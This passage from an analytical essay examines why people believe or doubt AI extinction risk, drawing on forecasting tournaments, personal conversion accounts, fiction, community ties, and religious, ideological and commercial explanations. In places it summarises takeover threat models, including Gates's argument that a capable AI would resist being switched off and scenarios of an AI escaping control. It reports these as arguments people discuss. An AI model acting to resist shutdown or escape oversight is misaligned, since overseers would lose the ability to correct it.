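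Rosenberg and colleagues also thought the two groups' worldviews differed on more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer than them.

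One concerned participant called the two ways of thinking "default-success", which assumes that humanity survives unless a series of things goes wrong, and "default-failure", which assumes that it dies out unless a series of things goes right. An invented example shows how much the starting assumption matters, even when each step looks reasonable. A sceptic lists four things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, gives each a 30% chance given the ones before it, and gets a probability of extinction below 1%. A concerned person lists four things that must all go right for humanity to survive, gives each an 80% chance, and gets a 41% chance of survival.

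This account of worldviews is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' reading of the discussions. They didn't measure worldviews separately or test whether changing someone's worldview would change their estimate. They also don't know why people reason so differently, though they suggest professional training and social incentives may contribute.

### Who was right about AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute scored the forecasts and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

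| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

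The specialists had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. These results count against the assumption that AI would develop slowly, but the superforecasters' caution about technology made them more accurate on other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. The specialists also overestimated by a wider margin than the superforecasters how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Four results on AI are too few to show whether the specialists did better there because they understood AI or because specialists tend to expect a lot from technology in general.

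Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

We can't tell from forecasters' accuracy so far whom to trust on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. This is only weak evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant, because the questions covered subjects as different as bioweapons and solar power. The AI questions also amount to fewer than four independent tests, since rapid progress in language models would make several forecasts wrong at once.

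Predicting test scores correctly also doesn't mean being right about whether a superintelligence would try to kill anyone. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of catastrophe if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant gave a slightly lower chance if it did than if it didn't. Faster progress should matter more to sceptics who expected dangerous AI only after 2100. They now have a reason to raise their estimates for this century, though how far depends on their other reasons for doubt.

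The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel may show whether people make such revisions. The panel, which the Longterm Wiki lists as a three-year project, tracks experts' predictions of AI progress, so researchers can compare their predictions from before and after a surprise. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

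## How founders, engineers and officials say they were persuaded

Forecasters hardly changed their views after months of organised argument, but many people in the technology industry say they once changed their minds about AI, and they can often name the book, friend or machine that prompted the change. Their accounts are the most direct evidence of how people come to these beliefs. But most are public explanations of their own thinking, given after the event, so they need checking against older records where those exist.

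### Seeing a machine do it

Geoffrey Hinton worked for fifty years on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain. For most of that time he worried about autonomous weapons and fake news. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had "always kind of ignored" the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. His view changed after PaLM, a language model built by his employer, Google, had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. He had believed for 49 years that brains were better than anything he could build, but he now thought that digital intelligence might be the better kind.

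Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that, at a conference the same week, Hinton instead stressed that many copies of one model can run at once, and that whatever one copy learns, all the others know. A person who understands quantum mechanics can pass that knowledge on only slowly and painfully. In a later interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, he again said that the thought that digital intelligence might simply be better than ours had made him nervous in early 2023.

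The two explanations complement each other, since the joke suggests that the machine understood something and the copying suggests how it could overtake us. But they don't obviously describe a single moment. Google had published PaLM's explanations of jokes in April 2022, a year before Hinton told a reporter that he had "suddenly switched" his views (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The switch may have been sudden, or it may have taken months and seemed sudden when he looked back.

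Hinton relied on instrumental convergence to argue that a cleverer machine would do harm, which neither the joke nor the copying shows. He argued that an AI able to set its own sub-goals would soon seek more control. Writers on AI risk had been publishing this idea since at least 2008. PaLM seems to have removed his reason for ignoring it, because he told Lazarus that until very recently the benefits of AI had looked certain and the risks "a long way off".

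Lazarus also pressed Hinton for a probability. Hinton first refused, then said that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should put each at 50%. The result depends on how we count the alternatives. If we split "AI doesn't kill humanity" into "AI stays under control" and "AI takes over but spares us", the same rule gives extinction a one in three chance. So Hinton's later figure of 10–20% doesn't prove that he had become less worried.

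Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, knew the same technology but drew the opposite conclusion. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* quotes him as expecting intelligent machines to bring "a new renaissance for humanity". He rejected the idea that machines would dominate people simply because they were smarter, and no demonstration of a model's abilities could have settled that question.

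The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, changed his mind in the autumn of 2026 about how soon superintelligence would arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier that year he would probably have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. Three months of debate and watching AI's progress led him to expect systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

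AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel reasons that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, and that AI research offers many such checks, such as how well a new model predicts text it has never seen. AI companies will also use a training method without knowing why it works, whereas mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs. If AI can do much of AI research, it could compress years of progress into a single year, and that progress would show up in other fields too.

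The philosopher Toby Ord had looked at the same record and stressed that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel quotes this but emphasizes its implication that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. They agree about what the models have done but disagree about which part of it matters for the future.

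Patel's memory of his earlier view is fairly well supported. A summary of an older interview on the Limitless Podcast gives his estimate as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, which doesn't fit with expecting superintelligence within four years. But people as well as mathematics influenced him in those months. He thanks three people for working with him on the essay, including Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. It is unclear from his account how much the theorems changed his mind and how much these people did. The change he describes is also about how fast AI will advance, and someone could accept all of it and still expect the outcome to be good.

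Some people who use AI every day did not see the same thing. One reader, Jim, asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI constantly, because Jim did and was not seeing this at all. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that current systems are worse than humans at almost everything, but replies that the forecast depends on the few tasks where they aren't. Two people with long experience of the same models can therefore form opposite impressions, depending on which tasks they give them.

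Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. Three days later Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Patel reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He is still not a sceptic in the usual sense, and both thought the situation called for serious planning.

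### Books, films and what founders take from them

Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard collected existing evidence about what AI researchers read and then interviewed twenty of them in the UK. Dillon (2022) summarises the study in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, and says literature plays a part in six areas: what researchers study, which careers they choose, how they form communities, how they communicate with the public, how they think about ethics, and how they picture the societies their work might lead to.

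There is some evidence that fiction shaped careers, and weaker evidence that it gave researchers their ideas. One interviewee gave Isaac Asimov's robot stories much of the credit for a decision to specialise in cognitive robotics, and so become a real-life version of Asimov's heroine, Susan Calvin. A researcher in network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made the team think about a cooler interface but did not give them their research ideas. Dillon concludes that claims of direct influence are very rare and often prove apocryphal, or at least less clear-cut than they seem.

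Fiction also gives people in the field a shared set of references. A major British AI centre named two of its communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a hint that she should read them. Several interviewees said they had to know *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein* to explain to the public why their own work was different, so citing a story often does not necessarily mean believing it.

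Twenty interviews can show that such influences exist, but not how common they are. People may also give their reading more credit when a literary scholar asks about it than when someone asks why they went into AI. The study concerns reading and research rather than AI catastrophe, so we can't tell from it whether science fiction fans were more worried than people who never read it.

The same caution applies to the founders' remarks about science fiction that Nautilus collects, including those of Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos on Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after a rich and peaceful civilisation. A founder may take a goal from a book (inspiration), take only names and comparisons from it (vocabulary), or come to think that something in it is true or likely (belief).

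| Person | Work | What the person said or did | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Banks's Culture novels | Named SpaceX's floating landing platforms after starships in the books | Vocabulary |
| Jeff Bezos | Banks's Culture novels | Called them a personal favourite when Amazon planned a television version | Enthusiasm, perhaps inspiration |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | Banks's Culture novels | Has recommended them as a picture of a good future with advanced AI | Inspiration |
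| Sam Altman | The film *Her* | Posted the word "her" on the day OpenAI presented a new talking version of ChatGPT | Vocabulary |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Says it led him to expect human-level AI by about 2028 | Belief |

The novels people admire are a poor guide to what they expect from AI. Musk, Bezos and Hassabis all admire the Culture novels, but Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, which is nearly the opposite of what happens in them. His warnings are much closer to the argument of Nick Bostrom's nonfiction book *Superintelligence*.

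Legg is the only person in the table whose belief clearly came from a book, and the book is non-fiction. He told Patel in 2023 that he had read Kurzweil around 2001 and concluded that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. The evidence for his account is stronger than most because he published a forecast centred on 2028 on his blog in 2011, long before it could make him look prescient.

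Some novelists doubt that founders read fiction well. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has praised Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, but Charles Stross told Nautilus that futures like the one in that novel could certainly be built but "absolutely shouldn't be". Lois McMaster Bujold added that fiction rewards drama rather than prudent problem-solving. If Stross is right, a story can inspire people to build the thing it warns against, so its influence on what they make is weak evidence that they took in the warning.

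David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher, traces his path into the field to the home page of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which treats even beauty and humour as things a theory of intelligence could explain (Gates, 2022, *Interview with David Duvenaud*). He says the page drew him to AI as a subject, and one can believe that machines might be creative without thinking that they will take over.

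### Forums, friends, grants and jobs

Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in AGI, as the philosopher Émile Torres recalls in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). Yudkowsky had been warning that AGI would probably kill everyone. Altman seems to have accepted that AGI was possible and enormously important, and then helped found a company to build it.

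Many alignment researchers cite Yudkowsky as an influence. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, prominent people in the field call his essays formative, along with his very long *Harry Potter* fan fiction, which teaches rationalist habits of thought. The fan fiction could influence people differently from a film like *The Terminator*, because readers who enjoy it may go on to LessWrong and argue with other people there.

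In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examine web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Forums and career advisers bring in people who want to do good and direct some of them towards AI risk. Those people then write papers and forecasts that the forums discuss, and their work gives later newcomers a reason to take the risk seriously.

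The article opens with a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading safety papers on the community's forums. Ahmed and colleagues say that her path resembles real ones. An analysis of institutions can show that such a path exists and who maintains it, but showing that the path creates belief would also require knowing how many people already believed when they started.

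Money is part of the account. Ahmed told Hendrix that the team began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field through the FTX Future Fund. Some professors used its grants to buy a semester off teaching, and thought no further about the ideas behind the money. Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt that November, yet by 2024 the community was bigger than ever. It had other donors. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the magazine's criticism of the field more credible, if anything.)

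People can accept a movement's grants or make friends in it without changing their minds. Ahmed described meeting people wearing effective altruism clothing who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. If people like that later come to agree, their friends probably influenced them more than any single argument did, though they may well remember the argument.

The community is close-knit. Transformer describes researchers who share offices, homes and partners with the people who fund or employ them. Newcomers to the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, must win the trust of existing members before they can join, even if they work on alignment for a living. *Big Picture AI Safety* drew on interviews with 17 specialists because many views exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations".

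Transformer warns that an isolated group can easily mistake agreement for evidence. But a close community would also form around a real danger that outsiders ignored, so closeness alone doesn't show that its members are wrong. Recruitment may also matter less now, because applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years.

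Working at an AI company can change beliefs too, though not always about AI. Kokotajlo was forecasting rapid AI progress on LessWrong before he joined OpenAI in 2022. When he left two years later, he said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AGI approached, so the job seems to have changed his opinion of his employer more than of the technology. Hinton's job at Google let him learn what PaLM did before the company offered it to the public. Others resist the beliefs around them. Torres has contacts at DeepMind who work on particular problems and criticize the grand visions that, in Torres's view, led to the company's founding.

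Some people also leave the movement. Torres spent ten years in it, much of that time on AI safety, then became one of its fiercest critics and turned to questions of social justice. Torres now sees the movement's beliefs as an ideology, and says that without it we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI at all. As a former insider, Torres knows the movement well, but also has reasons to remember it unkindly after breaking with it, and nobody can test the claim about AGI.

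### An hour of argument with 97 researchers

Most of these people chose to read or hear the arguments. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, presented the arguments in interviews with 97 AI researchers, most of whom had not sought them out. Of the 97, 92 were selected at random from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences.

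Gates asked the researchers what they expected from AI and then put two arguments to them, often using the example of an imaginary AI chief executive. The first was that designers would struggle to specify everything they care about, so a very capable system might pursue something slightly different. The second was that such a system would have an incentive to stop people switching it off, because it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off. Some researchers accepted both arguments. Others replied that engineers would test the system first, keep a human in charge, or simply not give it that kind of objective. A number thought the arguments were too remote from existing systems to be useful.

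These replies are relevant to Field's suggestion that sceptics don't know the research. Many of the researchers had not met the arguments in this form, yet they could immediately raise objections based on engineering practice. The dispute between the two sides is over whether testing and oversight would be enough.

Five to six months later, Gates asked the researchers whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 51% said it had. People can report a lasting effect without having changed their probabilities much, which may be why so many researchers said yes when the sceptical forecasters hardly changed their estimates after a median of 80 hours of work. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem, and now thinks it interesting but unlikely to matter, could truthfully answer yes. Some researchers may also have said yes out of politeness, because the person asking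 had spent an hour trying to persuade them. And there was no comparison group. Google announced PaLM between the interviews and the follow-up, so some researchers might have changed their views that year without speaking to Gates.

People can also doubt the usual arguments and still take the risk seriously. Around the beginning of 2020, the Alignment Newsletter summarised conversations with four researchers, including its own author, who were "relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk" and thought a sudden jump in AI's abilities fairly unlikely. Paul Christiano, one of the four, had always worked on alignment but doubted one particular account of how the danger would arise. He later put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%.

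### Two films and a scenario in Washington

In June 1983, at Camp David, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

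The sequence of events is unusually well documented, and the film clearly prompted Reagan's question. Both his question and the directive were about break-ins. The film also shows a machine that nearly launches the missiles by itself, but that part seems to have had no effect on policy. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had been warning about the security of military computers since 1967, so Reagan's concern came from an expert's warning that reached him through the film, not from pure fantasy.

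There is less evidence about what persuaded Joe Biden. In the autumn of 2023 his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which the villain is an AI that escapes its makers' control, at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been worried about AI before, "he saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards. Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, after seeing the film, and some people have told the story as though the film caused the order.

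That is unlikely, given the dates. Biden's administration had called the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House in May, two months before the film opened, and it announced voluntary safety commitments from them in July. According to the same report, Biden had also seen fake AI images of himself and learned that a few seconds of recording are enough to clone a voice. Reed's remark suggests that the film added to an existing worry, though it is an aide's anecdote and not Biden's own account.

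In May 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and three others had published the month before. In it, a race between the United States and China pushes a company to trust an AI that it can't control, and in one of two endings the AI kills nearly everyone. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if it had to. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

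Vance's answer shows that he took the race seriously, but not that *AI 2027* persuaded him. He had spoken of AI as a contest with other countries well before it came out, and someone with that view could read the scenario as confirmation, even though it was meant as a warning against racing. To show that the scenario changed his thinking, we would need a decision he made differently after reading it, and the public record contains no clear example.

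Officials probably hear about AI catastrophe more often from people than from films. In a conversation with the researcher Jacob Metcalf, Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer asked each guest at one of his AI forums for their p(doom). Metcalf said that effective altruist and longtermist groups were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Staff who advise politicians every week have far more chances to persuade them than a film does, but few politicians describe in public how their staff changed their minds.

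### Memory, reputation and the people nobody interviews

People tend to remember turning points and, once they hold a view firmly, to recall the evidence for it and forget the months when they were unsure. Old documents help researchers avoid relying on such recollections. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to study how literature influenced him. But even an archive can't show what Simon would have thought if he had read other books.

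These accounts also depend on what people choose to say and what reporters choose to print. Fortune wrote that Hinton resigned from Google specifically to share his concerns, but he gave Lazarus more mixed reasons. At 75 he found technical work harder, he wanted to praise Google's conduct and thought he would be more credible from outside, and he knew that employees censor themselves. The story of a scientist who quits to warn the world is simpler and spreads more easily. Employees who stay may say less. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for talk of its downsides, so what its employees publish may understate their worries. Founders also have commercial reasons to sound hopeful or alarmed.

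The choice of cases is probably the biggest problem. Suppose 1,000 researchers watch the same impressive demonstration, and 30 become much more worried, 20 become less worried and 950 don't change their minds. Journalists will want to interview the 30, and readers will conclude that the demonstration is very persuasive, even though it made only 3% of those who saw it more worried. LeCun's refusal to follow Hinton made the news because LeCun was already famous, but an unknown engineer who was unmoved by PaLM had no reason to tell anyone.

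Gates's random selection is the best protection against this among the studies here, but it misses people who declined to be interviewed and people who once believed and then drifted away. Torres left publicly and became a critic, but someone who read *Superintelligence*, worried for a year and then lost interest has no reason to write an essay about it. Researchers could count such people only if they had recorded those people's beliefs at the time.

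## Religion, ideology and self-interest as explanations

Founders and engineers who describe how they came to their beliefs about AI usually point to an argument, a book or a machine that impressed them. Outside observers often give causes that the believers wouldn't mention. Some see a new form of religion, others an ideology that a small network of people passed on to the AI companies, and others a sales pitch. Any of these causes could make a belief common in one industry whether or not it was true.

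### The comparison with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) finds the same three features in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world and in popular books about robotics and AI. The ancient writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected people to live there in purified bodies. The AI writers resent the limits of the body, look forward to a virtual world, and hope to enter it by copying their minds into machines. They expect to be immortal there because their minds could be copied without limit. In ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci traces the idea of salvation through technology back to Christian theology.

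Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, adds more parallels with religion: a god, a hell, prophets and a duty to convert others. The hell is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a member posted on the forum LessWrong. It imagines a future superintelligence that would do so much good that it wants to exist as early as possible, and so tortures everyone who heard of it and didn't help to build it. Yudkowsky banned the subject, saying it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein treats believers in the Basilisk as a larger or more influential community than any AI church, but gives no count of them. Yudkowsky's ban also weakens the comparison, because religious leaders don't usually forbid members to discuss hell.

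A few people worship AI openly. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future, closed it in 2021, and announced its return two years later with a "couple thousand people". Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that he regards the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as the same thing.

Epstein's claim about motive matters more because it covers people who reject religion. He thinks humans evolved religious patterns of thought to cope with their fear of death and the future, and that atheists in technology have fallen back on them. If so, they would keep believing in the singularity even if the evidence were poor. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky are a good test of the comparison, since both think superintelligence could transform human life but disagree about what will happen.

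| Claimed parallel | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with the mortal body | Takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day, hoping to live until the singularity | Has named perfect health and immortality among his ambitions for humanity |
| A perfected world to come | Expects it by 2045 | Hopes for it, but expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions |
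| New bodies or minds | Expects people to merge with machines | Would accept a better kind of being in our place, but fears that what replaces us won't be better |
| A god | "God doesn't exist … yet", in Cannon's summary of his view | Has called the superintelligences he would like to see "god-like", but expects the ones we would actually build to kill us |
| A guaranteed happy ending | Nearly | No |

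Kurzweil fits the comparison with apocalyptic religion well. Yudkowsky shares his hopes but does not expect them to be fulfilled, and that expectation is central to apocalyptic belief. Early Christians who read the Book of Revelation were sure that God would win and save the faithful. In Yudkowsky's forecast, a misaligned AI kills everyone, including those who saw it coming. He is closer to a prophet who warns that a city will be destroyed unless it changes its ways, but such a warning need not be religious, since an engineer who condemns a bridge does much the same.

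The form of a prediction therefore can't show that it is religious. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on existential risk, compares evangelical Christians, AI researchers and climate scientists, all of whom predict disaster. It raises the concern that unnoticed religious narratives may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the danger from AI relative to climate change. That could be right, but showing it would require finding the step in Ord's reasoning where a religious narrative took the place of evidence.

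Another parallel with religion is the wait for a total transformation of the world. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a millenarian project in this sense because its goal of human-level intelligence always seems to lie in the future. This describes the field's first sixty years better than the last few. AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad five years before the specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected it to.

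In LessWrong's 2016 survey of its members, 84% held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without any. At least half had therefore left their family's religion, as we would expect if belief in the singularity took the place of religion. But the same may be true of any forum full of young programmers, so the figure is weak evidence without a comparison group. Ozy Brennan, a critic of Torres, sees nothing sinister in atheists looking for meaning in improving this world, which *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* notes they have done since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933.

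Predicted dates offer a fairer test of the religious explanation. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, and Kurzweil expects the singularity by 2045. If those years pass without a singularity and believers choose new dates with the same confidence, the religious explanation will look much stronger. It looks weaker whenever believers change their estimates because of evidence. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, three of the concerned participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk because of how policymakers and the public had responded to it, a change that a need for salvation doesn't explain.

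### An ideology and its family tree

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. The table is based on Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

| Movement | Main idea | Claimed link to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to give people far longer lives and new abilities | The "backbone" of the bundle |
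| Extropianism | An organised form of transhumanism from the late 1980s | Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part |
| Singularitarianism | The singularity will help to bring about utopia | Google hired Kurzweil, its best-known advocate |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel, a former extropian who gave AGI its name, wrote a manifesto for it |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better | Yudkowsky founded LessWrong |
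| Effective altruism | Use evidence and reason to do the most good | Torres sees it as rationalists turning to ethics |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter enormously in ethics | Grew out of effective altruism |

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises Gebru and Torres's thesis. They argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that many of the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among the people who pursue it. Those people, they say, use the language of "safety" and of benefit to humanity to evade accountability.

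The links between people and money are the best-supported part of the thesis. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, has called a book on longtermism a close match for his philosophy. Altman credits Yudkowsky with getting him interested in AGI. The political scientist Henry Farrell gives a similar history in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), a review of a book by the science journalist Adam Becker. He adds that OpenAI began as a nonprofit because its founders didn't trust commercial interests to handle the singularity.

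Effective altruism fits the family tree less well because it began separately and joined later. According to Farrell, it came from utilitarian philosophy, and its members first focused on helping poor people in distant places, for example with mosquito nets. Some of its prominent philosophers later turned to the far future, and their ideas happened to suit the rationalists.

The link to eugenics is real but weak. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In a disturbing passage, the influential writer Nick Bostrom once listed a decline in intelligence, caused by less talented people having more children, among the possible threats to humanity's future. Showing that eugenic attitudes are widespread among people who build AGI would require surveying both them and comparable engineers who build something else. Torres instead relies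 mainly on quotations from leading figures.

The definition of a "TESCREAList" is also inconsistent. Torres first defines one as a person who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later in the same article as anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. There are 64 ways to accept at least four of the seven ideas, and 120 ways to accept at least two. A doctor who gives a tenth of her salary to effective altruist charities and enjoys reading LessWrong is a TESCREAList by the second definition but probably not by the first. Brennan complains that Torres writes as if everyone who accepts one of the ideas accepts the rest, when it isn't unusual for an effective altruist to worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

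Brennan accepts that the bundle describes a real set of shared beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. But they agree that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

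For the same reason, the bundle may well explain why people in California are arguing about superintelligence at all, but it can't explain why some expect it to kill everyone and others expect it to cure disease, since it includes both views. The bundle also didn't supply the argument for an intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good set out in 1959, some thirty years before the extropians organised.

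Becker combines ideology with religion and self-interest. He calls the shared outlook "the ideology of technological salvation" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), he described technology billionaires as "true believers" whose faith is that what is good for them is good for humanity. One of his examples is Altman's suggestion of building a superintelligence and asking it to solve climate change, which would first require using much more energy. This account is persuasive about why a hopeful belief would appeal to a founder, but less so about why a founder would believe that their own product may kill everyone, since most people would rather not believe that about their work.

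A survey could test the thesis by asking people who work on AI which of the seven ideas they accept, whom they read before they entered the field, and what they expect from superintelligence. If people with no ties to the movements rarely expected AGI or worried about catastrophe, Gebru and Torres would have strong support. Grace's survey of researchers is some evidence against a purely ideological explanation. Its respondents had published at the main AI venues, and most of them probably don't call themselves rationalists or longtermists, but their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was still 5% or more.

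### Catastrophe as a sales pitch

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Several critics then argued that such warnings serve the industry.

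In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour describes warnings of AI catastrophe as "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour argues that a machine that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, so people who warn about it are also telling investors that it deserves a large share of society's resources. The danger also becomes a reason for conscientious people to build the machine, because worse people will if they don't. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and his argument doesn't require them to be lying, because companies can profit just as easily from a sincere warning.

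Karl Bode and Ed Zitron, who both write about the technology industry, were more hostile. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, called the threat of extinction "completely unsubstantiated" and blamed news outlets that depend on advertising for spreading fear of it. He thinks this fear distracts people from the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer function. He does expect people to misuse AI, perhaps for bioweapons or attacks on power grids. But he describes the extinction warning as a claim that software will gain human-level awareness, whereas Coxon feared a system that people can't control, which need not be aware of anything.

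In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, Zitron (2026) objected that Coxon gave few specifics and said nothing about ChatGPT's alleged part in suicides or about pollution from the gas turbines that power data centres. Zitron thinks talk of an unstoppable machine leaves nobody responsible for badly made software. The criticism of Coxon's interviews is fair, but a person may leave out present harms simply because they think extinction would be worse.

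Other critics suspect that companies want regulation that suits them. If AI is seen as so dangerous that only a few trusted firms can handle it, the law may keep everyone else out. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it a more immediate danger than the machines.

Scott Alexander answered these accusations in October, relying heavily on dates. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's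 president, Greg Brockman, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking how to raise more money. If Hedley remembers correctly, Brockman was thinking hard about money but did not see talk of catastrophe as a way to get it.

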